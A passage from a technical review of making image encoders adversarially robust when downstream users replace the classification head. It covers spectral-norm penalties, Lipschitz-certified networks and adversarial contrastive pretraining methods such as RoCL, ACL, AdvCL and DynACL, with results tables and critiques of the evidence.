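where $\gamma$ sets its strength. The sum still limits the product because of the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which states that the geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. Applied to the squared norms, it gives

$$\prod_{l=1}^{m}\sigma(A_l)^2 \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\sigma(A_l)^2\Big)^{m}.$$

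If the squared norms of three layers sum to 3, their product is at most 1, and if they sum to 6, it is at most 8.

A smaller sum does not always mean a smaller product, though. If two layers have norms 2 and 0.5, the squared norms add up to 4.25 and their product is 1. If both norms are 1.2, the sum falls to 2.88 but the product rises to 2.07. This matters less than it seems in a plain ReLU network, because halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. Training can therefore even out the norms without affecting accuracy, and once they are equal, so are the two sides of the inequality.

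The sum covers every encoder layer but not the linear head. Yoshida and Miyato's 2017 spectral penalty has the same form but includes the head.

The derivation covers only weight matrices and activations, but the ResNets in the experiments also have skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard size. Scaling down all the weights of a convolution just before batch normalisation reduces the penalty without changing the network's output, so a low penalty does not show that a ResNet's encoder is insensitive. GELU, the activation in Yang and colleagues' smallest network, also slightly breaks the assumption that an activation's slope is at most 1. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), a study of robust vision transformers, gives GELU's maximum slope as about 1.12.

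### Finding the largest singular value

Computing all the singular values of every layer at every update would slow training considerably. Power iteration finds only the largest:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $A v$ and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $u$.
3. Compute $A^{\top}u$ and rescale it to length 1. This is the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The length of $Av$ approaches $\sigma(A)$.

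Each round shrinks the part of $v$ outside the top singular direction relative to the part along it. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 1, the ratio falls by a factor of nine per round. The vectors $u$ and $v$ also give the gradient of the penalty, since the derivative of $\sigma(A)^2$ with respect to $A$ is $2\,\sigma(A)\,u v^{\top}$.

One round at a time is enough because each update changes the weights only a little, so the previous $v$ is a good starting point. Yang and colleagues ran one round per update on MNIST, one every 24 updates for their CIFAR-10 networks and one every 160 on ImageNet. For convolutional layers, they found that one round every 20 updates performed about as well as an exact calculation before each update.

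*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, warns that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. The underestimate does little harm in a penalty, which only needs a direction in which to shrink the weights, but it can invalidate a proof of robustness, because a Lipschitz constant that is too small makes the certified radius too large.

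A convolution is also a linear map, but with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, its matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. If the image wraps around at its edges, the Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 blocks of 64 × 64, one per spatial frequency. The largest singular value across all the blocks is the layer's spectral norm, and power iteration can run on all the blocks at once. ResNets usually pad the edges with zeros instead, so the value is an approximation. The value also depends on the size of the image. Yang and colleagues recommend using the size of the test images, but they have not studied what happens when a user's images have a different size.

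*Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (Araujo, 2021) derives an upper bound on the singular values of a convolution that is quick to compute and close to the true value. It builds a Lipschitz penalty from this bound and combines it with adversarial training. The bound applies to convolutions, not to a linear head, so a penalty based only on it would leave out the head, as rep-spectral does.

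### Small networks: does leaving out the head matter?

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings and applied it only late in training. They measured adversarial distance with the Tangent Attack.

| Training data | Encoder | Penalty active during | $\gamma$ | Head in the tested classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, four points | one hidden layer | last 30% of training | 0.0001 | trained with the encoder |
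| MNIST | one hidden layer | last 20% | 0.001 | trained with the encoder, then refitted on frozen features |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | ResNet-18 | last 20% | 0.01 | trained with the encoder |
| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | ResNet-18 | last 10% | 0.01 | fitted on frozen features |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | last third of pretraining | 0.001 | new head, fine-tuned together with the encoder |

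The XOR task has four points in the plane, at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, with opposite corners in the same class. Neighbouring corners are 2 apart and belong to different classes, so no classifier can have an average adversarial distance above 1. Yang and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units on this task with no spectral penalty, with the all-layer penalty and with rep-spectral, using ten random seeds for each.

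Rep-spectral produced the largest distances and moved the decision boundary away from the points. The all-layer penalty hardly changed the boundary. At the same strength, it mostly reduced the head's weights and did not control the hidden layer, whereas rep-spectral kept the hidden layer's norm under control while the head's grew. A user who later replaces the head keeps the benefit of rep-spectral but loses most of what the all-layer penalty achieved.

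On MNIST, Yang and colleagues first tested the classifier with its original head. The rep-spectral and all-layer penalties both lowered accuracy slightly, but rep-spectral lowered it less and increased the adversarial distance more. They then froze the hidden layer and replaced the head with one fitted by logistic regression on the same training images. With the new head, rep-spectral no longer lowered accuracy, and it again gave larger adversarial distances than the all-layer penalty or no penalty.

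The MNIST test is the paper's most direct test of a replaced head, but the new head classified the same ten digits as the old one. Shafahi and colleagues found with adversarially trained encoders that changing the classes alone can reduce robust accuracy by a third. The MNIST test cannot show whether a similar loss would occur here.

### Can a new head undo the penalty?

An encoder could satisfy the penalty by uniformly shrinking its features, which would not make it more robust because a new head can scale them back up. The head's norm grows in the XOR network, which suggests that some of this happens.

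Yang and colleagues briefly address the problem when they explain why they penalise the Jacobian norm but do not control the length of the feature vectors. They argue that a later head can compensate for a uniform rescaling of the features, while a rescaling that differs between directions also changes the Jacobian norm. This explains why the feature length does not need its own penalty, but it does not rule out that training will lower the Jacobian norm by shrinking the features uniformly.

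The gradient of the spectral penalty gives a better reason to expect a real effect. It is proportional to $u v^{\top}$, so it weakens only the direction that the layer magnifies most, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks every direction in proportion. Repeated steps therefore reduce the largest singular values relative to the others, and rescaling the head cannot reverse that.

Whether this penalty helps a later task depends on which features help reduce the pretraining loss. Take the encoder from the earlier worked example, $g(x) = (x_1,\; x_2+10\,x_3)$, where $x_3$ is always 0 on clean data. If the pretraining label depends only on $x_1$, shrinking the second feature does not raise the loss, so the penalty scales the whole feature down, for example to $0.1\,x_2 + x_3$. The Jacobian norm falls from 10.05 to 1.005, but a new head that uses this feature still has an adversarial distance of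 only 0.1, because the feature is still ten times as sensitive to $x_3$ as to $x_2$.

Now suppose that the pretraining labels depend on both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The classification loss keeps restoring the weight on $x_2$ but not the weight on $x_3$, so the penalty shrinks the weight on $x_3$ towards zero and the adversarial distance for $x_2$ approaches 1. In this example, the penalty protects a later task only if pretraining already relied on the features the task needs. Large, varied pretraining tasks should meet this condition more often than narrow ones, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

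Adversarial distance does not change when a head cancels a rescaling of the features, so the gains in the XOR and MNIST experiments reflect real changes in the classifiers. Yang and colleagues describe the refitted MNIST head as unregularised, but their appendix gives a software library's default setting, which penalises the head's weights. Compensating for smaller features requires larger weights, which increase the penalty, so the smaller features may also have changed the fitted boundary. With 60,000 training images, this effect is probably small.

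### Deeper networks and self-supervised pretraining

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels and found that rep-spectral and the all-layer penalty both improved accuracy and robustness over no spectral penalty. The two penalties gave similar results, with perhaps a marginal advantage in robustness for rep-spectral. The similarity fits the design, because the penalties differ in one layer out of 18 here and in one out of two in the small networks. Omitting the head therefore matters less as networks become deeper.

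The gain came mostly from images that had been close to the decision boundary, which is more useful than a higher average alone. Yang and colleagues also measured the share of images whose distance from the boundary exceeded each of 15 thresholds, and rep-spectral's was the highest at every one.

Yang and colleagues then pretrained the same architecture with Barlow Twins, without labels, and fitted a logistic regression head on the frozen features. They applied the penalty to the layers up to the features, but not to the projection head. Accuracy and adversarial distance both improved slightly, and the most vulnerable images again improved. They list the small average gain as the more important limitation of their method and suggest trying larger pretraining datasets.

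The Barlow Twins loss may explain part of the weak result. It depends on correlations, which stay the same when the outputs are rescaled, so the encoder can shrink its features with almost no increase in the loss. The penalty may also have been active too briefly, since it was applied for only a tenth of the training. Both explanations are guesses because no experiment varied either factor.

### Transfer from ImageNet

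The transfer experiment starts from two ResNet-50 encoders, one that Yang and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet with rep-spectral and one pretrained without it. They attached new heads and fine-tuned for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Each fine-tuning run used either no penalty, rep-spectral, the all-layer penalty or batch spectral shrinkage, an existing penalty for fine-tuning.

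All the classifiers reached about 96% clean accuracy, but rep-spectral pretraining led to substantially larger average adversarial distances on 500 test images. Adding any penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced these distances, and the best combination was rep-spectral in pretraining and no penalty in fine-tuning. Penalising the encoder lowered clean accuracy by about 0.2 points.

They repeated the comparison on photographs of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes, with five runs each. Accuracy fell by at most about 2%, and the average adversarial distance rose by roughly 10%. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 changes its prediction at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A 10% increase would raise that to 0.077, while the smallest $\ell_2$ budget in most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This comparison is rough because it uses one image and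 a different network, but a 10% gain on a distance of this size would not make a classifier robust by the usual standards.

The encoder also changed during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues describe the changes as minuscule, and gave the encoder a fifth of the head's learning rate. But with new heads on frozen, ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, Salman and colleagues reached only 81% on CIFAR-10, and Shafahi and colleagues reached 90%. The 96% therefore probably depends on what the encoder learned during fine-tuning. The result shows that some effect of the penalty survives light fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about linear probing.

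None of the five experiments tests a frozen encoder on a new task, so they don't measure how much the penalty helps a user who trains only a linear head for such a task. The MNIST and Barlow Twins tests freeze the encoder but use images from the pretraining dataset, while the transfer tests use a new task but let the encoder's weights change.

The choice of attack also weakens the evidence. Gradient masking cannot explain the gains, because the Tangent Attack uses no gradients, but a stronger search might find closer adversarial examples for the penalised classifiers. Yang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-based attack, and they measured only $\ell_2$ distances. They also did not compare the penalty with adversarial training, although they say this comparison would be worthwhile. Rep-spectral takes little compute to try in pretraining, and the direction of its effect is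 fairly consistent, but there is no evidence yet that it can replace adversarial training.

### Penalising what the encoder does instead of its weights

A penalty can also act directly on the encoder's sensitivity to its input. In 2019, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida proposed penalising an estimate of the size of the Jacobian. The estimate uses the gradient of a random combination of the outputs, whose average squared length is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, so the full matrix need not be computed. This measures sensitivity at the training images instead of relying on the loose bound given by a product of norms. However, the penalty applies to the Jacobian of the whole classifier, $W J_g(x)$, which omits feature changes that the current head maps to zero. A penalty meant for a replaceable head would have to use $J_g(x)$ alone.

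Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise the encoder's response to random noise. For every training image $x$ they draw a neighbour $y$ by adding Gaussian noise, and add to the loss

$$\max\big\{0,\;\|g(x)-g(y)\|_2^2 - L^2\|x-y\|_2^2\big\}.$$

The penalty is zero as long as the encoder stretches the distance between inputs $x$ and $y$ by no more than a chosen factor $L$. It requires one extra pass through the encoder per batch, much less computation than adversarial training. It is motivated by the rule that a perturbation smaller than an image's margin divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant cannot change the image's classification. Khan and colleagues' theorem extends this rule to any head, linear or not.

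The experiments trained small convolutional encoders with a linear head, froze them, and compared three heads on the same features. The first was the linear head from training, without refitting. The second was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. The third was a prototype classifier, which stores one example image per class and assigns an input to the class with the nearest prototype in feature space. The table shows the effect of the penalty for $L = 0.032$. The stretch is the average factor by which the encoder changed the distance between an image and its noisy neighbour.

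| Dataset | Clean accuracy, linear head | Pairs above the limit | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.24% → 98.36% | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.97% → 76.31% | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 73.20% → 65.19% | 55% | 0.041 |

On MNIST, the penalty made classifiers considerably more robust. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the prototype head on the penalised encoder had about 53% accuracy, while every classifier on an unpenalised encoder had almost zero. With the penalty, the average $\ell_2$ change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the two linear heads.

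The gains on colour images were much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.194 to fool the prototype head, with or without the penalty. In their results section, Khan and colleagues describe a clear improvement for the linear heads on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at small attack budgets, but in their discussion they limit the improvement to MNIST. They conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the penalty.

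The choice of head also affects robustness in ways the theory does not explain. The support vector machine and the prototype classifier both aim for wide margins, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. But the prototype head gained more robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the support vector machine did best under PGD on Imagenette. A downstream user may therefore gain some robustness by replacing the linear head with another kind on the same features.

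Khan and colleagues call their results empirical, not certified, because the encoder often exceeded the limit even for random noise. The encoder must be considerably more sensitive in its worst direction than in a random one. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 input dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but an encoder with 64 outputs can respond to at most 64 independent directions if it is roughly linear over the range of the noise. Its largest stretch is then at least $\sqrt{3072/64} \approx 6.9$ times the typical one. Since the average stretch is 0.081, the largest is at least 0.56, or 17 times the target.

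A stronger penalty enforced the limit better but lowered accuracy. Raising its weight from 1 to 100 reduced the violation rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 40% and clean accuracy from 78% to 67%. On Imagenette, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 31%.

Khan and colleagues also warn against letting the attack maximise the Lipschitz term along with the classification loss, as they did in early tests. The term plays no part in the prediction, and including it made the classifiers look much more robust than they were. The researchers tested only with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and leave AutoAttack to future work.

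### Encoders with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant

A penalty cannot guarantee a given Lipschitz constant, because the optimiser trades it off against the rest of the loss. Brau and colleagues describe two stricter approaches. In one, the network stores an unconstrained matrix for each layer and applies a transformed version whose spectral norm cannot exceed 1, such as the matrix divided by its largest singular value. In the other, the optimiser keeps each weight matrix orthogonal, so that multiplying by it preserves length. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole encoder.

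Such an encoder suits a replaceable head well. Each image is safe against $\ell_2$ perturbations smaller than its margin, whatever the task, and the user can compute the margin for any new linear head from one pass through the network. For the guarantee to be large, though, pretraining has to keep the later classes far apart under a constraint that limits how far it can spread the features.

A user may be able to certify a classifier's robustness without the encoder's weights. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) is designed for users who can reach an encoder only through a cloud service, which offers two functions. The first returns an image's features. The user can then apply any existing certification method to the head, to find a radius in feature space within which its prediction stays the same. The second function takes the image and this radius, and converts the radius into one for changes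 to the image itself. Qu, Jia and Gong report that pretraining the encoder with a spectral-norm penalty lets users build more robust classifiers.

Certified networks are less accurate on clean images. Brau and colleagues explain that the training loss usually has a temperature setting, and that raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further. Menon and colleagues compare published networks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, about 0.14. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

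| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, convolutional | 77.0 / 60.0 | – | – |
| SLL, residual | 73.3 / 65.8 | 46.5 / 36.5 | – |
| CHORD LiResNet, residual, with generated images | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 |
| CertViT, transformer | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT, transformer variant | 73.6 / 65.2 | 44.5 / 35.8 | 36.2 / 28.1 |

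The wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues trained without a defence had 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best certified network in the table is 8 points below that, and the others are 18 to 22 points below. The guarantee covers only small perturbations, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 12 times as long as the largest one covered. The developers also trained each certified network together with its head, so these figures show the accuracy lost to the constraint in the best case. A head that a user fits later on a frozen encoder may have smaller margins.

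Certificates can also fail for numerical reasons. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in the reference software for GloRo. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

The biggest obstacle for current encoders is their architecture, since the leading self-supervised encoders, such as the DINO family, are mostly vision transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. The product of spectral norms behind rep-spectral therefore does not bound the Jacobian of these encoders. LipShiFT avoids this by replacing attention with an operation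 that shifts some channels between neighbouring positions. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

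## How can a feature extractor be trained on adversarial examples without labels or a head?

Weight penalties on the encoder gave only small gains in the transfer tests. The alternative is to adapt adversarial training to self-supervised pretraining, as several groups have done since 2020. Most of them use PGD to increase SimCLR's contrastive loss instead of a classification loss, so the perturbation makes two views of one photograph look like views of different photographs.

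### An attack on the match between two views

Let $t$ and $t'$ be two random alterations of an image (cropping, colour distortion and so on), $h$ the projection head, and $\ell_{\mathrm{con}}$ the contrastive loss, which also compares each view with the other images in the batch. The min-max problem becomes

$$\min_{g,\,h}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,t'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(h(g(t(x)+\delta)),\;h(g(t'(x)))\big)\Big].$$

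No label $y$ and no linear head $W$ appear in it. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced this form of attack with a method called RoCL, for robust contrastive learning. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and alter each one in two random ways, giving $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$.
2. Start from $t(x)$ and take PGD steps that raise the contrastive loss, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of $t(x)$. The encoder now tends to confuse the resulting image, $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$, with some other photograph in the batch.
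3. Compute the contrastive loss with both $t'(x)$ and $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$ as matches for $t(x)$. Add a weighted second term that matches $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$ with $t'(x)$.
4. Update $g$ and $h$ to lower the total.

The gradient that PGD follows in step 2 closely resembles the one in supervised adversarial training. Write $z$ for the projection head's output scaled to length 1, and $Z$ for the matrix whose rows are the $z$ vectors of all the other views in the batch. Then

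$$\nabla_x\,\ell_{\mathrm{con}} = \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,J_z(x)^{\top}\,Z^{\top}(\pi - e_p),$$

where $J_z$ is the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to the pixels, $\pi$ holds the probabilities that the loss assigns to the candidate matches, and $e_p$ has a 1 for the true match. In the supervised gradient, $W$ stood where $Z$ stands now. The other images in the batch therefore act as a temporary head, and each batch brings a new one.

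This eases the problem of the discarded head, because training no longer protects only the directions that one fixed $W$ uses. The problem remains, though, since the user still discards the projection head $h$. Kim and colleagues' projection head maps the 512 features of a ResNet-18 encoder to 128 numbers, so around any image there are at least 384 independent directions in which a small feature displacement leaves $z$ almost unchanged. A later linear head may rely on those directions.

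### Adversarial pretext tasks

Shortly before the contrastive methods, *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) generated adversarial examples for older self-supervised tasks. These are classification tasks whose labels are generated automatically, so PGD works on them unchanged. In Rotation, the network identifies the multiple of 90 degrees by which an image was rotated. In Jigsaw, it identifies how the pieces of an image were shuffled. In Selfie, it picks the patch that belongs in a masked position.

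Adversarial pretraining on the Selfie task followed by adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 3.83 points more robust accuracy and 1.3 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training from random weights. But when Chen, Liu and colleagues compared all combinations of ordinary and adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning, most of the robustness came from the adversarial fine-tuning. Pretraining mainly saved time, since the best robust accuracy came after 46 to 50 epochs of fine-tuning, depending on the pretraining task, compared with 99 epochs from random weights.

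The small number of classes may be one reason pretraining added so little robustness. Rotation prediction has four classes, so the differences between the rows of its final layer span at most three dimensions, and adversarial training on it restrains the features in very few directions. Different tasks also left the encoder open to different attacks. The team therefore pretrained on all three tasks at once and added a term that pushes the tasks' input gradients toward right angles with one another, so that the perturbations cover more directions. Together with an ensemble of fine-tuned models, this raised robust accuracy by a further 3.59 points.

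### How robust is RoCL?

RoCL was the first of these methods to be evaluated mainly with a frozen encoder. Using a ResNet-18 and a linear head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, Kim and colleagues measured 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The corresponding figures were 91.25% and 0.63% for ordinary SimCLR, 81.63% and 44.50% for supervised adversarial training, and 77.03% and 48.01% for TRADES. Under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, which none of the models had been trained on, RoCL reached 63.82%, compared with 59.26% for supervised adversarial training and 57.93% for TRADES.

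These figures probably overstate RoCL's robustness. Its accuracy was still 39.74% after 100 PGD steps, but *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports only 26.12% under AutoAttack. The stronger attack may not account for the whole difference, because the RoCL classifier in that paper also had lower clean accuracy, 77.90%, and so was probably a different network. For the other contrastive encoders that the paper tests with both attacks, accuracy was only about 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Either PGD overestimates RoCL's robustness unusually much, or the version of RoCL in that paper was less robust.

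Kim and colleagues also tried other losses for the attack. Maximising the squared distance between the two outputs gave 40.12% robust accuracy and 88.35% clean accuracy, while maximising the angle between them gave only 9.30% robust accuracy. They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective, though the squared distance gave 4.6 points higher clean accuracy and only 0.15 points lower robust accuracy. At 16/255, the contrastive loss gave 1.7 points higher robust accuracy than the squared distance.

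Of these studies, RoCL's transfer test comes closest to what a downstream user does. An encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and moved to CIFAR-10 had 73.93% clean accuracy and 18.62% accuracy under attack. An encoder moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 had 45.84% and 15.33%. Both results are slightly better than those of Shafahi and colleagues, who used supervised adversarial training and a larger network. But 18.62% is less than half of RoCL's accuracy under attack when it was pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself, so pretraining without labels did not prevent the loss of robustness on new data.

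### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to combine SimCLR with attacks. The first perturbs both views of an image, the second perturbs only one, and the third, called dual stream, adds the contrastive loss of two clean views to that of two perturbed views. The last column of the table gives accuracy, in per cent, under PGD after adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

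| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Both views perturbed | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| One view perturbed | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Perturbing both views lowered clean accuracy below that of a network with no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how demanding the loss is when it covers only worst cases. The dual-stream version uses an ordinary contrastive loss alongside the adversarial one, and the name ACL (adversarial contrastive learning) usually refers to this version.

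ACL also needs a change to batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages of these statistics stored during training. Clean and adversarial images produce different statistics, so one set of stored averages suits neither. ACL therefore keeps separate normalisation parameters for each kind of image, while the two streams share all other weights.

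With a single set, the dual-stream encoder reached only 73.15% clean and 40.10% robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, and its robust accuracy was nine points below that of a network trained from random weights. With two sets, robust accuracy was similar whichever set the fine-tuning started from (52.36% and 52.82%). But the choice matters greatly for a frozen encoder, as Jiang and colleagues showed by fitting only a linear layer. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

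| Normalisation parameters | Head trained on clean images | Head trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean stream | 91.02 → 0.20 | 82.63 → 0.28 |
| From the adversarial stream | 79.76 → 30.31 | 74.22 → 44.22 |

The convolutional weights are the same in both rows. A user who loads the clean stream's parameters gets a classifier with 91% clean accuracy and no robustness, and could mistake it for the better choice by measuring only clean accuracy. An organisation that releases such an encoder therefore has to state which stream's parameters to use. Letting the stored averages adapt to clean downstream images may remove some of the robustness in the same way, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

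The gap between the two heads in the lower row is 14 points, so the head trained on clean images did not use all the stable information in the frozen features. Carletti and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised encoders.

### Pseudo-labels and high-frequency views

A gap like this led Fan and colleagues to ask whether contrastive pretraining could make a classifier robust when its head is trained only on clean images. They argue that robustness is lost because pretraining and classification are different tasks, even when both use the same images. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes.

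The first is where the attack starts. Earlier methods perturb a view that random cropping and recolouring have already altered heavily, whereas a real attacker perturbs the whole image. AdvCL leaves the two altered views unperturbed and adds a third, $x+\delta$, made by perturbing the original image $x$.

AdvCL also adds a fourth view that contains only the fine detail of the image. The method applies a Fourier transform, deletes all frequencies within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and transforms the rest back. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that networks owe much of their accuracy on new images to these high frequencies, and that attackers concentrate their changes there. Matching the fine detail to the other views should make the encoder use it in a way that agrees with the rest of the image. With $x_h$ for the fine-detail view, pretraining minimises

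$$\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\;t'(x),\;x+\delta,\;x_h\big).$$

Finally, AdvCL uses labels that need no human annotation. A separate network, which Fan and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet without labels, extracts features from every image. A clustering algorithm groups similar feature vectors, and each image's group number serves as its pseudo-label for adversarial classification during pretraining. The head that predicts these groups is discarded after pretraining, like every other pretraining head, but groups of similar images resemble the classes of a later task more closely than single photographs do.

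Fan and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 encoder with a head trained on clean images gained 3.44 points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier self-supervised methods. Luo and colleagues found that the gain depends on ImageNet pretraining. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, AdvCL reached 42.57% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 37.62% for ACL. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 instead, AdvCL's AutoAttack accuracy fell to 37.46% and its clean accuracy fell from 80.85% to 73.23%, so the new views by themselves brought no advantage over ACL. Luo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the pseudo-labels clearly carry information from a much larger collection of images.

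### Strong augmentation works against robustness

Random alterations of the training images, or augmentations, matter more in contrastive learning than in supervised training. The contrastive loss does not directly train the encoder to give photographs of two different cats similar features. But severe cropping can reduce both photographs to similar patches of fur, and since the encoder has to match each patch with the rest of its own photograph, the two cats end up with similar features. With mild alterations, views of different cats seldom look alike, and the features separate the classes poorly.

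The same severe alterations make adversarial training less effective, as Luo and colleagues showed with two measurements on CIFAR-10. They first used a standard statistic to measure the distance between the distributions of altered training images and test images. This distance was six times as large with the contrastive augmentations as with the mild cropping and flipping of supervised adversarial training. The encoder therefore learns to withstand attacks on images that differ a good deal from the test images, and robustness on one kind of image may not extend to another.

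They also measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes. If it is below 16/255, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make the two images identical, and no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Earlier work had found that every pair of CIFAR-10 classes is further apart than this under the mild augmentations of supervised training. The distance fell almost to zero under the contrastive augmentations. Luo and colleagues point to photographs with completely black or white regions, since a crop inside such a region looks the same whatever the photograph shows.

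Moderate augmentation recovers only part of the lost robustness. Augmentation strength $s$ ranges from 0 (only horizontal flips) to 1 (the full contrastive recipe). At $s=1$, a crop can be as small as 10% of the image, and at $s=0.5$ it covers at least 55%. ACL's robust accuracy rose to 41.79% at $s=0.5$, still more than four points below supervised adversarial training.

Their method, DynACL, lowers the strength during training instead. For epoch $t$ out of $T$, with a period of $K=50$ epochs,

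$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T}.$$

With $T=1{,}000$, the augmentation strength $s$ falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. Early on, strong augmentation helps the encoder learn which images belong together, and later, weaker augmentation makes the training images more like the test images. DynACL also shifts weight from ACL's clean stream to its adversarial stream as $s$ falls, so that near the end the adversarial loss counts almost five times as much as the clean one.

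A variant, DynACL++, adds about 25 epochs of adversarial classification on pseudo-labels. Unlike AdvCL, it creates these labels by clustering the features of its own clean stream, so it needs no other data. It first trains a linear head to predict the pseudo-labels from frozen features, then trains the whole network on them with the TRADES loss.

Luo and colleagues tested the two additions to ACL separately and together. The pseudo-label stage alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 37.62% to 43.24%, the changing schedule alone raised it to 45.04%, and the combination raised it to 46.46%. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two additions partly fix the same weakness.

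### Frozen and fine-tuned results compared

The next table gives Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18. The columns are the three protocols for training the head, and each entry shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The perturbation budget is presumably the usual $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, which they use in their analysis of the same dataset.

| Pretraining | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
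|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 → 46.23 | 83.22 → 47.00 | 80.23 → 48.96 |
| RoCL | 77.90 → 26.12 | 75.62 → 29.69 | 78.51 → 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 → 37.62 | 76.57 → 40.91 | 82.11 → 49.46 |
| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from CIFAR-10 | 73.23 → 37.46 | 73.15 → 37.28 | 82.31 → 48.58 |
| AdvCL, pseudo-labels from ImageNet | 80.85 → 42.57 | 79.41 → 42.54 | 83.27 → 49.97 |
| DynACL | 77.41 → 45.04 | 72.87 → 45.72 | 81.84 → 50.54 |
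| DynACL++ | 79.81 → 46.46 | 78.84 → 47.95 | 81.94 → 50.31 |

The table reports 2023 results for methods from 2020 to 2023, so it does not cover anything published since 2025. Every encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10 images and then used with a new head to classify CIFAR-10 images. Because the kind of image stayed the same, this is an easier test than most downstream users face.

The self-supervised methods span 20 points with a frozen encoder and a clean-trained head, but less than six after adversarial full fine-tuning, where the best is 1.58 points ahead of supervised adversarial training. RoCL gains 19 points from full fine-tuning and DynACL++ gains four. The results in the last column therefore mostly reflect the fine-tuning.

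DynACL++ exceeds supervised adversarial training by 0.23 points in the first column, which Luo and colleagues call a first for a self-supervised method, but its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the supervised method still scored higher under AutoAttack, with 23.27% against 20.05%. They also compare only against basic adversarial training, not TRADES or other stronger supervised methods.

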